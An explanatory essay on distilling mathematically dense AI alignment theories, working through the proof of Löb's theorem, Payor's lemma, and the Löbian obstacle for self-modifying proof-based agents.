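# Explaining mathematically dense AI alignment theories to non-specialists: what was learned and what was lost

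## What does it mean to distil a formal alignment theory?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. Many alignment researchers run experiments on language models. A smaller group describes an idealised agent or learner mathematically and proves what it will or won't do. They hope the guarantee carries over, at least in part, to real systems too capable to check by trial and error. Four such programmes are the Löbian obstacle to self-trusting agents, logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory. All four rest on mathematics that most people in the field never learned, so other people have tried to explain these theories to the rest of the field.

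In AI alignment, distillation means rewriting existing research so that people who could not follow the original can understand it. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for an unrelated practice, training a small model on a large one's outputs. An explainer is a single piece of distillation, which may be a post, cartoon, talk, dialogue or interview. *Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020), the AI Alignment Forum's entry on distillation, defines it more loosely as making a complex subject easier to understand, and relies on a 2017 essay.

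### Research debt and the call for distillers

*Research Debt*, a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter, borrows the idea of technical debt from programming, where software is written in a way that is quick now and troublesome later. Olah and Carter argue that research builds up a similar debt when people publish half-digested ideas and nobody goes back to digest them, so each newcomer has to struggle through the mess alone. Newcomers tend to take pride in that struggle, which Olah and Carter compare to climbing a mountain where somebody could have built a staircase.

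If a writer spends effort a explaining an idea and each of N readers spends effort b understanding it, the total effort is a + bN. Only the readers' effort is multiplied by N, so with a large audience even a small improvement in the writing is worth a lot of work. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves more than a day in total. Inside a research field the total effort is greater, because everyone has to understand everyone else. Once the field passes a certain size, people can't keep up and retreat into specialisms.

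Five years later, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) applied the idea to his own field in *Call For Distillers*. He wrote that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at putting their results into a form other people can follow, and that those who do it reasonably well spend a lot of time on it. After working out the rough mathematics of a result about abstraction, he himself had needed about two months to explain it decently in a post. He still didn't think the explanation was very good, and he had yet to write the post on why the result was interesting.

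Wentworth's remedy was to have two kinds of distiller. An "independent" distiller would take published work and add motivation, new examples and an intuitive explanation of the argument. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though for a somewhat broader audience than Wentworth had in mind. An "adjunct" distiller would work with one researcher or a small team and write up their ideas as they developed, as Mark Xu had done for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. This saves the researchers time, and the adjunct may also speed up the research by finding good examples. A wave of distillation contests and projects followed, with mixed results.

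Distilling a theory can save time overall even if few people read the explanation. Two months of writing is roughly forty working days, so if forty people read the result carefully, it has to save each of them one day to break even. That should be easy when the original papers take weeks to work through. But the author has to put in those two months, while the time saved goes to the readers. Olah and Carter thought this was the main reason researchers don't distil, because time spent explaining is time taken from new results. People who would happily do the work full-time find no career path in it.

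Olah and Carter argued that a field can't leave explanation to less skilled non-experts, because a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much skill as the original discovery. Some people who later took up the call for distillers were less strict. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that people who wouldn't make very effective alignment researchers might do more good as distillers. Wentworth himself asked for real skill, above all the ability to invent examples and to extract the core story from a piece of mathematics. But his lists of what distillers contribute don't mention keeping track of the conditions under which a theorem holds.

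### Objections to the word and to the idea

Several people who commented under the post disliked the name. Distilling a liquid concentrates it by removing the excess, but a dense proof with hardly a word of English in it is already concentrated. A struggling reader wants the same proof with examples and diagrams, and with the hard step explained in two different ways. One commenter thought "dilution & blending" was more accurate, because he could often put the core of an idea in a few sentences, but the steps between them were too large for the reader or relied on knowledge the reader didn't have. Someone else proposed "pedagogy", which another commenter found too broad because it also covers such things as how long a lecture should run before a break.

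A writer who sees distilling a theory as concentrating it will cut, and a theorem's qualifying clauses are the easiest thing to cut. Seeing it as diluting gives the writer room to keep those clauses and explain what they rule out.

Other commenters doubted that explaining is a separate activity from research. Researchers also read things, get confused and then become less confused; they just don't always write down how. Someone who works through a theory in order to teach it may find a mistake in it, and finding a mistake is original research. One commenter suspected that the separation comes from picturing alignment as mathematics, where the unit of work is a theorem that may be badly written but is hard to dispute. Much conceptual alignment work looks more like a long argument spread over posts, papers and talks, in which people keep changing their assumptions, so restating a position clearly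 is already a way of taking part. *The Benefits of Distillation in Research* partly supports this view. It defines distillation to include any reorganising of existing ideas into a new perspective, and the only difference from research that its author could name was that a distiller doesn't continue or formalise the ideas.

A mathematician in the same discussion was wary of excusing researchers from explaining their work. He worked in two areas of geometry, one where authors are expected to explain thoroughly and one where incomplete explanations are standard. People in the second area sometimes move faster, but they also leave gaps in the foundations that cause problems later, and occasionally a critical point is in a detail that nobody wrote down.

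### Three terms from the mathematics

In the theory of learning agents, a *hypothesis* is one possible description of an agent's environment. For a doctor seeing a patient with a cough, "this patient has flu" is a hypothesis, and it leads the doctor to expect certain test results.

A *prior* is the confidence an agent gives to each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A doctor might start at 80 per cent for a cold, 15 for flu and 5 for pneumonia. Brittany Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that no agent can list every possible environment in advance. If the patient has inhaled a peanut and the doctor's list doesn't include that possibility, no test result will raise its probability above zero.

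A *proof system* is a fixed set of starting statements and fixed rules for deriving new ones. In sudoku, the printed digits act as the starting statements, the ban on repeats in any row, column or box supplies the rules, and every digit a player can deduce is like a theorem. Anyone can check a deduced digit without knowing how the player found it. Unlike sudoku, a proof system strong enough for arithmetic can also express statements about what the system itself can prove.

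### The four programmes

The Löbian obstacle arises when an AI system that acts only on proofs may rewrite itself or build a successor. How can such a system come to trust a successor that reasons with the same proof system? In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask the wider question of which of its own properties an agent will have no motive to change over time. The original work uses first-order logic and the theory of what proof systems can prove about themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) announced it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* as some 20,000 words for mathematicians or the highly mathematically literate.

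Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to settle, such as "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) combines logic and the theory of computation with an analogy to stock trading. The paper runs past 120 pages, about fifty of them appendices of proofs, and describes its algorithm as impractical.

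Infra-Bayesianism extends the case of the peanut to the whole world. It is a theory of how an agent should learn and act when the true environment is not among its hypotheses. It rebuilds the theory of reinforcement learning (agents that learn from reward) using convex sets of measures in place of a single probability distribution. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy warned that readers would have to load a "tower of novel concepts" into their heads. They later added a note directing newcomers to Gelb instead.

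Singular learning theory began in statistics, with Sumio Watanabe. It studies how models behave as data accumulates when many different parameter settings give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. Its tools come from algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations define, including the points where those shapes cross themselves or form a cusp. Liam Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, thought this reliance on algebraic geometry was probably why the AI community had largely overlooked Watanabe's 2009 book. Simon Pepin Lehalleur's (2024) lecture slides, *Singular learning theory*, open with a rough one-sentence version of the key result: the singularities of a certain function control how well the model does in the long run. That sentence is so condensed that a newcomer would learn almost nothing from it.

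### What has to survive

Explaining any of these theories involves two kinds of material. The *formal core* is the definitions, the theorems, and the conditions under which the theorems hold. A *motivating assumption* is a claim about real agents or AI systems that must be true for the theorems to matter to alignment. Carroll separates the two at the start of his sequence. He says that Watanabe proved the core theorems rigorously, but that their precise bearing on modern deep learning and their use for alignment remain speculative. Yudkowsky likewise acknowledged that the content of the tiling paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work.

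Given this distinction, the objection that explaining can't be separated from research seems about half right. A theorem and its conditions are written down, so anyone with the training can check an explainer against them. Motivating assumptions are part of the long argument that the commenter described, and stating one plainly may give people something clear to disagree with for the first time.

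Even for the formal core, comparison is less simple than it sounds. If Olah and Carter are right that good explanations transform ideas, an excellent explainer may share hardly a sentence or a symbol with the original paper. What one can ask is whether it still does the original's work. A formal core survives an explainer if:

1. what the explainer says is true;
2. the conditions of each theorem are still visible;
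3. a reader could get the right answer in a new case.

Laplace's rule of succession, a piece of ordinary probability theory that Gelb uses for another purpose, shows how the parts can be separated. If a coin has landed heads s times in n flips, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (s + 1)/(n + 2), so seven heads in ten flips gives 8/12, or two thirds. The formula follows from two conditions: every flip has the same unknown chance of heads, regardless of earlier flips, and all values of that chance were equally likely at the outset. The first condition alone is enough for the forecast to converge on the true chance as the number of flips grows.

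An explainer that said "Keep counting, and in the end your forecasts will come out right" would be false. Gelb gives a sequence that starts with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails, with each run twice as long as the last. After these fifteen flips there have been five heads and ten tails, so the rule gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 65 per cent. The next sixteen flips are all heads. At the end of every run, the rule gives a probability close to two thirds to the outcome that does not appear in the next run, and the forecast never settles.

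A more careful writer might say, "For many coins, the forecast settles on the right number." That is true, but it leaves out the condition, so the reader can't tell which coins are meant.

A third version is true and states its condition openly: "If every flip has the same chance of heads, whatever came before, the forecast settles on that chance." Whether it meets the last part of the test depends on what the reader can do with it. Suppose a machine alternates strictly between heads and tails. A reader who has understood the condition will notice that the chance of heads keeps switching between one and zero, so the statement doesn't apply. With a little arithmetic, they will also work out that the forecast approaches one half and stays there, even though the next result is always certain. A reader who has only memorised the sentence may well expect the forecast to start following the pattern.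 One worked example of a coin that breaks the condition would probably have prevented this mistake, which is a point in favour of dilution.

An explainer could pass all three parts without showing that any real coin meets the condition. That hardly matters for coins, but a theory about future AI systems is motivated by the assumption that those systems will meet its condition, and this assumption needs separate evidence.

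## Does the Cartoon Guide to Löb's theorem prove the theorem or only illustrate it?

Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) goes through both the statement and the proof of the theorem in a few pages of drawings, whose main character is called PA. The theorem, which gives the Löbian obstacle its name, limits what a proof system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. In a blog post of the same name, Yudkowsky explained that he and Marcello Herreshoff had wanted to see the truth of the theorem at a glance. He added that a system's inability to trust a copy of itself might be an issue for self-modifying AIs.

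A drawing can make readers feel they have seen why something is true even if it doesn't contain a proof. We can check whether the Cartoon Guide proves Löb's theorem by writing out the proof and looking for each line in the cartoon.

### What arithmetic can express about its own proofs

PA stands for Peano arithmetic, a proof system for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if zero has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all whole numbers have it. The notation ⊢ X means "PA proves X".

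Gödel found that PA can also express facts about proofs. He gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so that checking whether a given number codes a correct proof of a given sentence becomes a calculation, and PA can express calculations. So "some number codes a PA proof of X" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians write as □X. In English, both ⊢ X and □X are read as "X is provable", but ⊢ X is a claim that a person makes about PA from outside, while □X is a sentence inside PA, which PA may or may not prove.

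Löb's theorem rests on three facts about the box, known as the derivability conditions:

1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A. Checking a finished proof is a calculation, and PA can carry it out.
2. ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half, and PA can prove this.
3. ⊢ □A → □□A. PA can prove the first condition about itself.

The arrow is the logician's "if … then", which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false.

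Löb's theorem is that if ⊢ □C → C, then ⊢ C, where ⊢ means "Peano arithmetic (PA) proves" and □C is the sentence "PA proves C". So PA proves □C → C only for sentences C that it can prove anyway, even though it has never proved anything false. Yudkowsky's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who found a PA proof of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is correct" could turn it into a proof of the conjecture.

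If C is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, □C → C amounts to the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved that, it would also prove 0 = 1. This is a case of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook, states the general theorem that no consistent, sufficiently strong theory whose axioms a computer could list can prove its own consistency.

### The ten lines

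Yudkowsky prepares the reader with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then Santa Claus exists if the sentence is true, and we have supposed that it is, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists.

The Open Logic Project, an open-source logic textbook, derives Löb's theorem from the same argument by replacing "is true" with "is provable" and "Santa Claus exists" with an arbitrary sentence C. The joke sentence then becomes L, which PA can prove equivalent to □L → C, or "if L is provable, then C". The proof from there takes ten lines. The last column gives Yudkowsky's own label for each panel.

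| Line | PA proves | Reason | Label in the cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L ↔ □(□L → C) | L is equivalent to □L → C; conditions 1 and 2 | Unpack the box |
| 2 | □C → C | the theorem's hypothesis | Löb's hypothesis |
| 3 | □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C) | condition 2 | A3 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □C) | lines 1 and 3 | 1, 3, B1 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | condition 3 | A2 |
| 6 | □L → □C | lines 4 and 5 | 5, 4, B2 |
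| 7 | □L → C | lines 6 and 2 | 6, 2, B1 |
| 8 | □(□L → C) | condition 1, applied to line 7 | 7, A1 |
| 9 | □L | lines 8 and 1 | 1, MP |
| 10 | C | lines 9 and 7 | 9, 7, MP |

A1, A2 and A3 are Yudkowsky's names for conditions 1, 3 and 2, respectively. B1 and B2 are ways of chaining implications, and MP is modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and A → B. One reader noticed that the label on line 9 should cite line 8 as well as line 1.

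Up to line 6, the proof follows the Santa Claus argument. If L is provable, then □L → C and □L are both provable, and therefore so is C. If the box meant "true", this would already give C. So far it gives only □C, and the step from □C to C is the hypothesis, which PA uses for the first time at line 7. Unlike the other lines, line 8 follows from the fact that PA has proved line 7, not from line 7 by logic inside PA.

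The cartoon gives all ten lines in this order, with a reason for each. It assumes the three conditions, which Yudkowsky lists as "ingredients", and the existence of L.

### How L refers to itself

PA has no way of writing "this sentence", so Yudkowsky says L must contain a "self-replicating recipe", and he draws a sentence that unpacks into a copy of itself. He also gives an English version, a tongue-twister about the result of substituting a phrase into itself. Logicians get the same effect from the diagonal lemma.

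Take any property F of sentences that PA can express through their code numbers. Here, a sentence has F if its being provable would imply C. Consider a formula with a blank in it: "F holds of the sentence that results from taking formula number __ and writing that same number in its blank." This formula has a code number too, say 1,000 (a real one would be enormous). Writing 1,000 in the blank produces a sentence, L, which states that F holds of the sentence that results from taking formula number 1,000 and writing 1,000 in its blank. That resulting sentence is L itself, so L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then C".

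The tongue-twister has this same structure, with quotation marks in place of code numbers, so a patient reader can find the idea in the cartoon. The cartoon doesn't explain why the construction works inside PA. Substitution has to be expressed as an operation on numbers, and PA has to prove that the operation gives the right result. Yudkowsky writes only that line 1 follows trivially from the way L is built.

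Textbook-style proofs skip the same steps. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* cites the diagonal lemma and assumes the three conditions. A complete proof takes much more work. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, gives a computer-checkable proof that builds on an earlier formalisation of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The cartoon is therefore about as complete as Arbital's proof, and more explicit about what it relies on than its format would suggest. Unlike a logic textbook, though, it has no earlier chapter that establishes the lemma and the conditions.

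### A proof that 2 = 1

Yudkowsky ended the post with what he called a medium-hard puzzle. The deduction theorem is the standard result that if adding a hypothesis H to a proof system makes it possible to prove F, then the system without H proves H → F. Löb's theorem, in the puzzle's wording, lets us prove C "whenever we have ((◻C)->C)". Applying the deduction theorem to Löb's theorem gives (□C → C) → C for every sentence C. If C has no proof, then □C is false, so □C → C is true, and therefore C is true. Every sentence without a proof, including 2 = 1, would then be true.

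The trouble is that "have" is used in two senses. Löb's theorem applies only if □C → C is a theorem of PA. The deduction theorem requires a proof of C in PA with □C → C added as an axiom, and Löb's theorem doesn't supply one. If C is 2 = 1, adding □C → C amounts to adding the statement that PA is consistent. If PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, as practically everyone believes, then so are the enlarged system's, and it doesn't prove that 2 = 1. One commenter made this point in the simple cipher that forum users use to hide spoilers.

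Yudkowsky wanted a more exact diagnosis, and hinted that it had to mention one of the ten lines. If H, the sentence □C → C, is added as an axiom, lines 1 to 7 still hold, but line 8 fails. Condition 1 permits a box around anything that PA proves, and line 7 now depends on H, which PA may not prove. The box still means "PA can prove", not "PA with H added can prove". Another commenter wondered about using the second meaning throughout. That would fix line 8, but line 2 would then fail, because H applies only to proofs in PA and not to those in the larger system.

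Douglas Knight and Larry D'Anna named line 8. D'Anna found it by removing the outer "PA proves" from each panel and trying to run the argument inside PA, until he reached a step that no rule of first-order logic allows. He and others had found the fault in the puzzle's wording before the hint. Some of them saw no reason to examine a valid proof to explain a misuse of its conclusion, since the point of proving a theorem is that one can then use it without going back to the proof. They were right that quoting the theorem exactly is enough to avoid the error, but explaining why the exact wording matters requires line 8.

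Other answers were wrong. One reader doubted the propositional logic, though that logic is correct. Another blamed the premise that 2 = 1 has no proof, on the grounds that PA can't prove its own consistency. But the premise is almost certainly true, so the argument would still lead from a truth to a falsehood. A third corrected the formula to (□C → C) → □C, which has the same fault. The correct formula, □(□C → C) → □C, also has a box around the whole hypothesis. Much later, a reader who had found this formula on Wikipedia removed one box from each side, got the absurd result again, and gave up after what they described as hours of thought. Someone replied that without those boxes, line 8 would require X → □X, which means that every truth is provable.

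Nearly all of these mistakes confuse ⊢ with □, or lose track of which system the box refers to. The cartoon's text is precise about this. Its hypothesis is that PA proves "a proof of C implies C", and the puzzle deliberately left out "PA proves". The drawings are less precise. Another commenter complained that they show PA stating that PA makes a statement as if this were just PA making a statement twice. In logical notation, the outer layer is ⊢ and the inner one is □. A reader of a later post on the theorem asked how the two symbols differ, after looking for the answer in the cartoon and not finding it.

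### A proof that refers to itself

Andrew Critch (2022), in *Open technical problem*, called the cartoon the best attempt he had seen at making the theorem intuitive, and "still quite confusing". He blamed L. Documents often refer to themselves and nobody minds, he observed, whereas people rarely meet a lone sentence about itself. So he asked for a proof of Löb's theorem in which the proof as a whole does the self-referring, like a quine, which is a computer program that prints its own code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a paper on programs that can reason about one another's behaviour, poses the same open problem. The new cartoon would need only four lines:

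1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore C is provable.
3. By assumption, if C is provable, then C.
4. Therefore C.

Critch thought he could work out the details himself in about three months. Yudkowsky first asked whether the opening two lines, which don't mention the assumption, would let PA prove that any sentence is provably provable. Critch answered that "this proof" covers all the lines, including the one with the assumption. He also pointed out that the original cartoon was only a picture of L unpacking itself, and that the same picture would work for a proof.

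The first line is hard to justify because a finite proof can't check itself step by step. The checking would take at least as many steps as the whole proof, and the remaining lines would add more. One commenter suggested replacing "this proof" with "the usual proof of Löb's theorem". Given the assumption, the usual proof does produce a proof of C, so the first line becomes true and the rest follows. Yudkowsky objected that readers would then have to work through Löb's theorem before they could follow the simplified proof of it, and that alert readers would notice the circularity. Critch agreed that this would be cheating. Another commenter argued that the circularity arises because giving an unfinished proof access to its own code number is the hard part of Löb's theorem. Critch conceded that his version would need most of the standard machinery and some extra, but he still thought it would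 be worth having for people who find a self-referring document easier to accept than a self-referring sentence.

*Löb's Lemma* is more modest and keeps L. It separates the part of the proof that doesn't use the hypothesis, □C → C, from the part that does. The first part is the lemma, which says that if L is equivalent to □L → C, then □L is equivalent to □C. One half of that equivalence is line 6 of the cartoon, and the theorem follows from the lemma in six short lines. This rearrangement removes nothing from the proof, but it makes it easier to see where the danger is. As a commenter on *Löb's Lemma* put it, replacing truth by provability weakens the Santa Claus sentence so that it no longer causes a paradox, and adding □C → C restores its full strength.

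Critch also used the deduction theorem in his proof of the lemma. After a reader questioned whether that was safe, he added a warning that the box still means "PA can prove", whatever extra assumption is made. Forgetting this is also the mistake to avoid in the 2008 puzzle.

### Payor's lemma

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) presented a result, found by the alignment researcher James Payor, that does not need L: if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Here is the whole proof.

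1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x is true, then so is any implication that ends in x.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by condition 1.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 5 and 3.

The proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor condition 3. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, notes that it therefore works in K, the weakest of the standard logics for operators like the box. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that a proof that the group will cooperate guarantees that it does. By the lemma, a group that will cooperate once it has verified its own trustworthiness does cooperate. Critch estimated that this argument for cooperation takes about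 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 using Löb's theorem.

None of this gives an easier proof of Löb's theorem. If □X meant X, all three derivability conditions would still hold trivially. Payor's lemma would hold too, since its assumption would become (x → x) → x, which is equivalent to x. Löb's theorem would fail, because its hypothesis would become C → C, which is true of every sentence, and not every sentence is a theorem. So the three conditions alone are not enough to prove Löb's theorem. A proof also needs L, or something that serves the same purpose. Under this reading of □, no such L exists when C is false, because L would have to be equivalent to its own negation. The cartoon therefore leaves as a picture the construction of L, a step that Löb's theorem needs and Payor's lemma does not.

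Payor's lemma can replace Löb's theorem in arguments about cooperation, but not as a limit on what a system can prove about its own reliability. For example, two programs that can read each other's code might play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. The usual argument that two FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem.

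Payor's version cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would imply the opponent's cooperation. In a comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Payor described his idea as looking at what the opponent is thinking, but assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether you cooperate, the answer is yes. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) compares the two arguments by how many layers of one player imagining the other they need, which is two for Payor's and four for Löb's.

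*Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) reports that Payor's condition for cooperating is equivalent to the original one, so the two programs behave alike and only the reasoning is simpler. That equivalence still depends on Löb's theorem. Abram Demski similarly observed in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that the decision procedures the two results suggest are closely related when the box means provability, but that the link between them is a consequence of Löb's theorem.

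Demski hoped that Payor's lemma might also work for agents that are only fairly sure of things, where Löb's theorem fails. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) he proved such a version but wasn't satisfied that its assumptions were reasonable. Kumar then argued that an existing probabilistic logic met those assumptions. Demski replied that the argument wrongly equated having probability 1 with being provable, and Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused.

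### The cartoon and the three-part test

The cartoon proves Löb's theorem if the reader grants the three conditions and the existence of L. It passes the first part of the test, since its statements about PA are true and the only slip anyone found is the label on line 9. It mostly passes the second, since the words "PA proves" precede the hypothesis and Yudkowsky reminds readers not to confuse the hypothesis with L. But a reader who follows the pictures more than the words can easily confuse ⊢ with □.

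The puzzle is close to a ready-made test of the third part, getting the right answer in a new case. Several people passed and several didn't. But they were volunteers on a forum, some already knew logic, and at least one admitted to not having read the article, so we can't tell from the thread how much the cartoon taught anyone. The thread does show that the cartoon should have included a panel in which somebody merely adds □C → C to PA as an axiom and C still doesn't follow. That would have prepared readers for the puzzle, whereas all of Yudkowsky's examples, from Goldbach's conjecture to 1 + 2 = 5, concern what would follow if PA proved □C → C.

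## What do explainers of the Löbian obstacle assume about trust?

Löb's theorem is about arithmetic, but it becomes a problem for AI when an agent that acts only on proofs has to approve another agent of the same kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described such agents in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They refined the work at two workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. If an agent will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, goals included, they called it "tiling", because the result is a repeating pattern.

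### Deriving the obstacle

Suppose an agent A looks after a greenhouse. It uses a proof system T, at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe for the plants. A wants to build B, a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same T. Building B is an action, so A first needs a proof in T that building B is safe.

A can't work out in advance what B will do, or it would have no need of B. It has to argue in general terms:

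1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore whatever B does is safe.

A can establish step 1 by reading B's code. Step 2 has to be a theorem of T, because A acts only on what T proves. For a given action, step 2 is the sentence □C → C, where C states that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only if it also proves C. To establish step 2 for every action, T would therefore have to prove every action safe, including running the heater until the greenhouse burns down. If T proves only truths, it doesn't prove this, so A can't approve B by this argument, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

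T may still be perfectly reliable. A person reading the three steps would accept the second without much thought, and would probably be right. A can't accept it, because its rule allows it to use only what T proves. For the same reason, A can't use this argument to show that it will act safely tomorrow, even if nobody changes its code.

### The descending chain and a way around it

One response is to give B a weaker system. Call some basic system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred generations the last agent uses T₀ and can't approve anyone in this way. Merging all these systems into one gains very little. An agent that uses the merged system can approve a successor that uses any of the numbered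 systems, but not one that uses the merged system itself, so the number of generations after it is still finite. Each generation can also prove less than the one that built it, even though the aim is to improve the AI.

Benja Fallenstein found a workaround, called parametric polymorphism, that lets every generation use the same system. It extends arithmetic with a symbol κ and a limited rule of trust. The symbol stands for an unspecified whole number. Under the rule, if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, then the statement holds for κ − 1.

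In the greenhouse, A now has to prove that the plants will survive the next κ nights. A handles the first night itself and then hands over to B, which must prove that the plants will survive κ more nights. By the rule of trust, A can count on κ − 1 of B's nights. Adding the first night makes κ, so A can approve B.

The rule never leads to a falsehood, provided that ordinary arithmetic doesn't. When κ is zero, the rule has no effect, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. That makes the rule correct for κ = 1, which makes it correct for κ = 2, and so on. A person outside the system can therefore conclude that the plants will survive any number of nights. The agent can't, because it can't even prove that κ is greater than zero. So the method suits goals that divide into stages. If the goal is that the plants will flower some day, with no κ in it, the obstacle returns in full.

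Other workarounds restrict the environment. Earlier work had shown that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic, convenient facts about their surroundings. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that networks of cause and effect with a particular structure meet this condition.

### "Only a weaker reasoner"

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post that later rejects the problem, gives the usual summary, which is that an agent can trust only the reasoning of an agent with a strictly weaker system. Trusting here means formally proving that the other agent's conclusions will be true. The LessWrong wiki entry *Tiling Agents* defines trust in the same way, but adds that the setting is deterministic and that all the agents share the same axioms.

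The short version is false as a statement about agents. A can approve B, a far stronger reasoner, if B can only open or close a vent and A can prove that both actions are harmless. A can also use B's results if B hands over finished proofs in T, because A can check them line by line. The difficulty arises only when A must approve B's conclusions before seeing them and some of the available actions are dangerous.

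Even if a system is weaker than PA, PA may be unable to prove it consistent. For each finite set of its own axioms, PA can prove that the set is consistent. Suppose we add all of these consistency statements to a very weak arithmetic. PA proves every axiom of the new system, which is strictly weaker than PA. But if PA proved the new system consistent, it could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

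The 2013 paper had already stated the assumption that the short version most needs. Demski and colleagues credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It says that a theory of tiling must allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's actions and has to approve the successor based on more abstract properties. Without this principle, A could work through all of B's future actions. The paper also treated the link between proof and action as a first attempt. A commenter on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* pointed out that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blamed the obstacle on a naive version of that link, and that their solutions changed both the logic and the conditions for acting. Readers of the summary alone are likely to mistake the obstacle for a law about all reasoning minds.

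### Does the limit matter in practice?

In an online debate about MIRI's research, a graduate student who had worked on program verification doubted that the obstacle mattered. He argued that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well, and that nobody had shown why an AI should find it harder. Programmers also prove facts about software every day, although in theory no general method can decide such questions for every program. He wanted a concrete example of an AI running into the obstacle, and every example he could think of seemed to be evidence that it didn't matter.

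He then sketched an alternative in which the AI may replace its procedure for choosing actions only if it can prove that the new procedure will, after some point, always score higher than the old one. Proving this for an arbitrary procedure may be impossible, but the AI chooses which procedure to propose. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and list every possible move from one region to another. A computer can then always determine whether a bad region can be reached, because the diagram of regions and moves is finite. The AI would miss some improvements that were safe but too hard to prove safe, but he didn't think that was a great loss.

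A researcher who was writing a paper on the obstacle replied that the student had confused it with undecidability, which means that no method works for all programs. MIRI's argument didn't depend on undecidability. MIRI had started from the student's strategy of requiring a proof for every modification. That strategy looks safe because people assume that a modification with a safety proof is in fact safe. The student was relying on that assumption himself, but an AI restricted to proofs in T can't.

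The researcher's main example was a long series of AIs, each built by the one before. The designers of the first AI can't examine the millionth, because it doesn't exist yet and they wouldn't understand its design principles, so finite diagrams don't help them. They have to argue that it is safe because a safe AI built it. The first AI, which isn't much wiser than they are, has to be able to argue in the same way.

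A third participant proposed a more everyday test. A robot arm in a box bakes cakes, and a safety module vetoes any plan that might press a button that kills a puppy. The robot may rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The question is whether the module would stop the robot from replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

Whether the obstacle blocks this trivial change depends on what the module has to prove. If it must prove that the rewritten robot will never harm the puppy, and its argument relies on the new robot having a reliable safety module, the obstacle blocks the change. If it need only prove that the new robot will be no worse than the old one, the change is easy to approve, because both routines put a list in the same order. The student also proposed comparing the new program with the old. But a comparison is easy only when the two programs behave alike or the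 new one is simple enough to analyse. To install a cleverer safety module whose decisions it can't foresee, the robot needs general trust again.

The researcher conceded that nobody could describe a real AI that hits the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe an AI of the relevant kind. The case for working on the obstacle rested on a guess about how much confidence self-modification requires. The researcher considered a digital copy of a human brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. The researcher expected that a copy relying on careful human reasoning would either ruin itself or stop for lack of confidence. The arithmetic partly supports this. If each of a billion changes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the copy's values, about a thousand will do so. The copy has at least an even chance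 of keeping its values only if the risk per change is no more than about one in 1.4 billion.

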